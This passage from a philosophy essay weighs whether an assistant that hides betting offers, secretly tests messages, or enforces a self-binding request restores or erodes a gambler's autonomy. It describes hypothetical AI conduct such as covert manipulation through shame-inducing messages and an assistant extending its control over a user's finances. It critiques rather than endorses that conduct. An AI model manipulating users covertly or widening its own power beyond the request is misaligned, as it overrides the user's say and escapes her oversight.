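With the offers hidden, she can still bet when she decides to, and there is far less to draw her back when she decides not to. Her decision makes more difference than it did before the assistant intervened, as it would if her autonomy were being restored. Secret timing also reduces her betting, but her decision makes slightly less difference.

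The defender's argument can still work in a more extreme case. Suppose the app influences Mara so strongly that she bets in nine variations after deciding to bet and in eight after deciding not to. Her decision then makes a difference of only one. If secret messages lowered these figures to six and three, the difference would rise to three, so even a hidden influence can restore some autonomy. The messages would still be a poor choice if openly hiding the offers would restore more.

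The defender also needs evidence that the bad influence was as strong as he says. In the Sky Betting case, the Court of Appeal held that the trial judge was not entitled to find that the company had used cookies to send the gambler personalised marketing. A company that secretly steers Mara has usually made no comparable effort to find out what the app did to her. An assistant she talks to all day may also not remain the weaker influence for long.

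### Testing messages until she stops

In version (c), Mara loses autonomy, and this verdict is nearly as firm as the one on version (a). Her own decision hardly affects what she does. The assistant's adjustments explain her quiet evenings, and the company could get her betting again by reversing the target. She is richer and bets as often as, on reflection, she wants to, but she has much less say in the matter than before.

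A philosopher with a purely hierarchical view of autonomy would disagree if Mara is glad to be rid of the habit, but the case of the surgeon who operated on her in her sleep counts against that view.

If the app's secret testing reduced Mara's autonomy, the assistant's secret testing can reduce it too, even though the assistant has a better goal. A defender may say that the app had been doing the same thing to her for years. That gives somebody a reason to help her, but not to hide the help from her.

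The verdict is less certain for some evenings. Suppose the assistant tries 40 messages, finds that a plain statement of last year's losses works best, and sends only that from then on. She now gets the same information as in version (a), and on an evening when it persuades her, she seems to be acting on a good reason of her own. But the assistant will drop that statement as soon as something else works better, and some of the other 39 messages may have worked by making her ashamed. So she may lose little or no autonomy on those later evenings, but she has still lost some over the six months.

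### Asking to be restrained

Version (d) is a case of self-binding, in which a person asks others to restrain her later. The usual example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens' song, which lured sailors to their deaths. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged them to let him go. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) says he often asks his graduate students how the crew know which Ulysses to trust. The same question comes up when Mara, who asked the assistant in January to keep her from betting, tells it at ten o'clock one evening to leave her alone.

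Mara's earlier request shouldn't take priority just because it came first, since people often change their minds for good reasons. *Binding the Self* (2023) argues that a person can bind herself only to the extent that her earlier will expresses values she still holds better than her later will does. If Mara still cares most about saving for a holiday and is simply craving a bet, her January request should count for more. It should no longer do so if she has had a pay rise, thought it over and decided that betting on Saturdays is a hobby worth paying for.

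Psychiatry has a more developed model. Some people with bipolar disorder spend a lot of money or take other risks during manic episodes. While they are well, they can write a self-binding directive asking for involuntary admission to hospital in certain circumstances, such as when a partner notices behaviour they described beforehand (Ruhr University Bochum, 2023). They can also say which treatments they want and which they refuse. Mara could do much the same by asking the assistant to ignore her until morning if she opens the app after losing money that day.

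Scholars disagree somewhat about what such directives protect. Matthé Scholten, quoted by the university, says they give the person greater autonomy. *Protecting autonomy as authenticity using Ulysses contracts* (van Willigenburg, 2005) argues that they protect autonomy as authenticity, by upholding a person's deepest concerns, but not autonomy as sovereignty, which is her management of herself.

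This seems right about the evening when the assistant ignores Mara, since she plainly has less say then. It is less convincing about the year as a whole, because she decided that there would be such evenings. *How to Justify Enforcing a Ulysses Contract* (2008) also takes a longer view, arguing that respecting a patient's autonomy means neither looking back to his past wishes nor considering him only at the present moment. Bovens also thinks that a person who lets his spouse nudge him towards healthier meals still acts autonomously, because he gave her permission. If he later forgets the arrangement, he may not experience much autonomy at dinner, but he did exercise agency in setting it up, as Behavioral Scientist says of people who nudge themselves.

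Mara's habit also counts in favour of her request. The app had been pushing her to bet more, so its influence can't easily explain why she asked for help betting less.

Mara asked the assistant to test messages on her and adapt them until she stopped. Her request presumably covers reminders about her holiday, but it doesn't obviously cover lying to her, reading her private messages to find out what upsets her, or steering her friendships because one friend bets. She may have to accept some secrecy about the methods, since a message might stop working if the assistant explained it each time. People in drug trials accept something similar when they agree not to know which pill they are getting. But she can rule out some methods in advance and read a full record afterwards.

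A broad consent form wouldn't settle this either, even if it were legally valid. Lawyers writing in the New Law Journal note that, after the Sky Betting decision, a company may still owe wider duties of fairness when it knows or ought to know that a person's autonomy is compromised.

If the assistant stops as soon as she tells it to, she keeps the final say, but the arrangement may fail on the evenings she was worried about. If it never stops, she is bound for life by one decision she made in January. A delay that she chose herself is a reasonable compromise. If she tries to cancel after one of the triggers she described, the assistant might not act on it until morning, but if she cancels on a calm afternoon, it would obey at once.

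Someone also has to decide whether a trigger has occurred. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice*, a systematic review, lists the difficulty of assessing mental capacity as one reason against such directives. It calls for safeguards including informed consent, help with drafting and independent review. Independent review matters even more for Mara, because an assistant whose target is to stop her betting shouldn't be the only judge of whether she really wants it to stop.

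**Whether the methods change what she would request.** Suppose the assistant finds that Mara bets least after it reminds her how often she has broken promises to herself. By June she believes she can't be trusted with money, and she asks the assistant to take over her bank account. She is sincere and can explain why she wants this. But neither her January request nor her June request gives the assistant good authority to take over. The January request covered only betting, and the assistant's own messages helped produce the self-doubt behind the June request.

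The assistant should therefore be slower to accept requests that extend its power than requests that reduce it. If months of messages have made her rely on it more, that reliance could easily be why she asks for more help, but not why she asks for less. Before accepting a larger role, the assistant could switch itself off for a few weeks and encourage her to talk to someone else.

Some changes in what she wants will still be her own. After a few months with little betting, she may discover that she enjoys watching football more when she has no money on it, and ask the assistant to help her stop completely. She would have learned this from her own experience, and she could check whether it is still true when the assistant is off.

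So Mara probably gains autonomy in version (d), provided that the assistant keeps to her request and she can withdraw it. This verdict is fairly firm. Without those conditions, version (d) soon resembles version (c), except that she agreed at the start. Even with them, a relational philosopher may object if the company is free to change the target. On Klenk's definition, the assistant still manipulates her, because it picks messages for their effect and not to show her reasons. But she asked it to do so for a purpose of her own, so the manipulation may not reduce her autonomy.

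### Common errors

People who say that Mara "was never free anyway" are comparing her with someone who has never been influenced by anything. Critics who object to version (a) because the figures influenced her make the same mistake. Neither group can usually say what she would have done without the assistant, or how much her own decision would have mattered.

A company would also be wrong to treat a good outcome as proof of autonomy. Mara bets on two evenings in ten, as she wanted, so the company may conclude that it respected her choice. But the same argument would justify the friend who stole her phone, if the theft led to the same result.

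Someone who treats every cause of her choice as control will count her father, the rain and the assistant alike, and may then infer that the assistant is as harmless as the rain. This ignores what would happen if the influence had a different aim. Of the sources of influence here, only the company behind the assistant could reverse its target this afternoon.

Finally, a company may rely on approval that its own intervention produced. One warning sign is that all its evidence dates from after the messages began. Another is that it takes Mara's thanks as proof that the assistant works and her complaints as proof that she still needs it, so nothing she says could count against the intervention.
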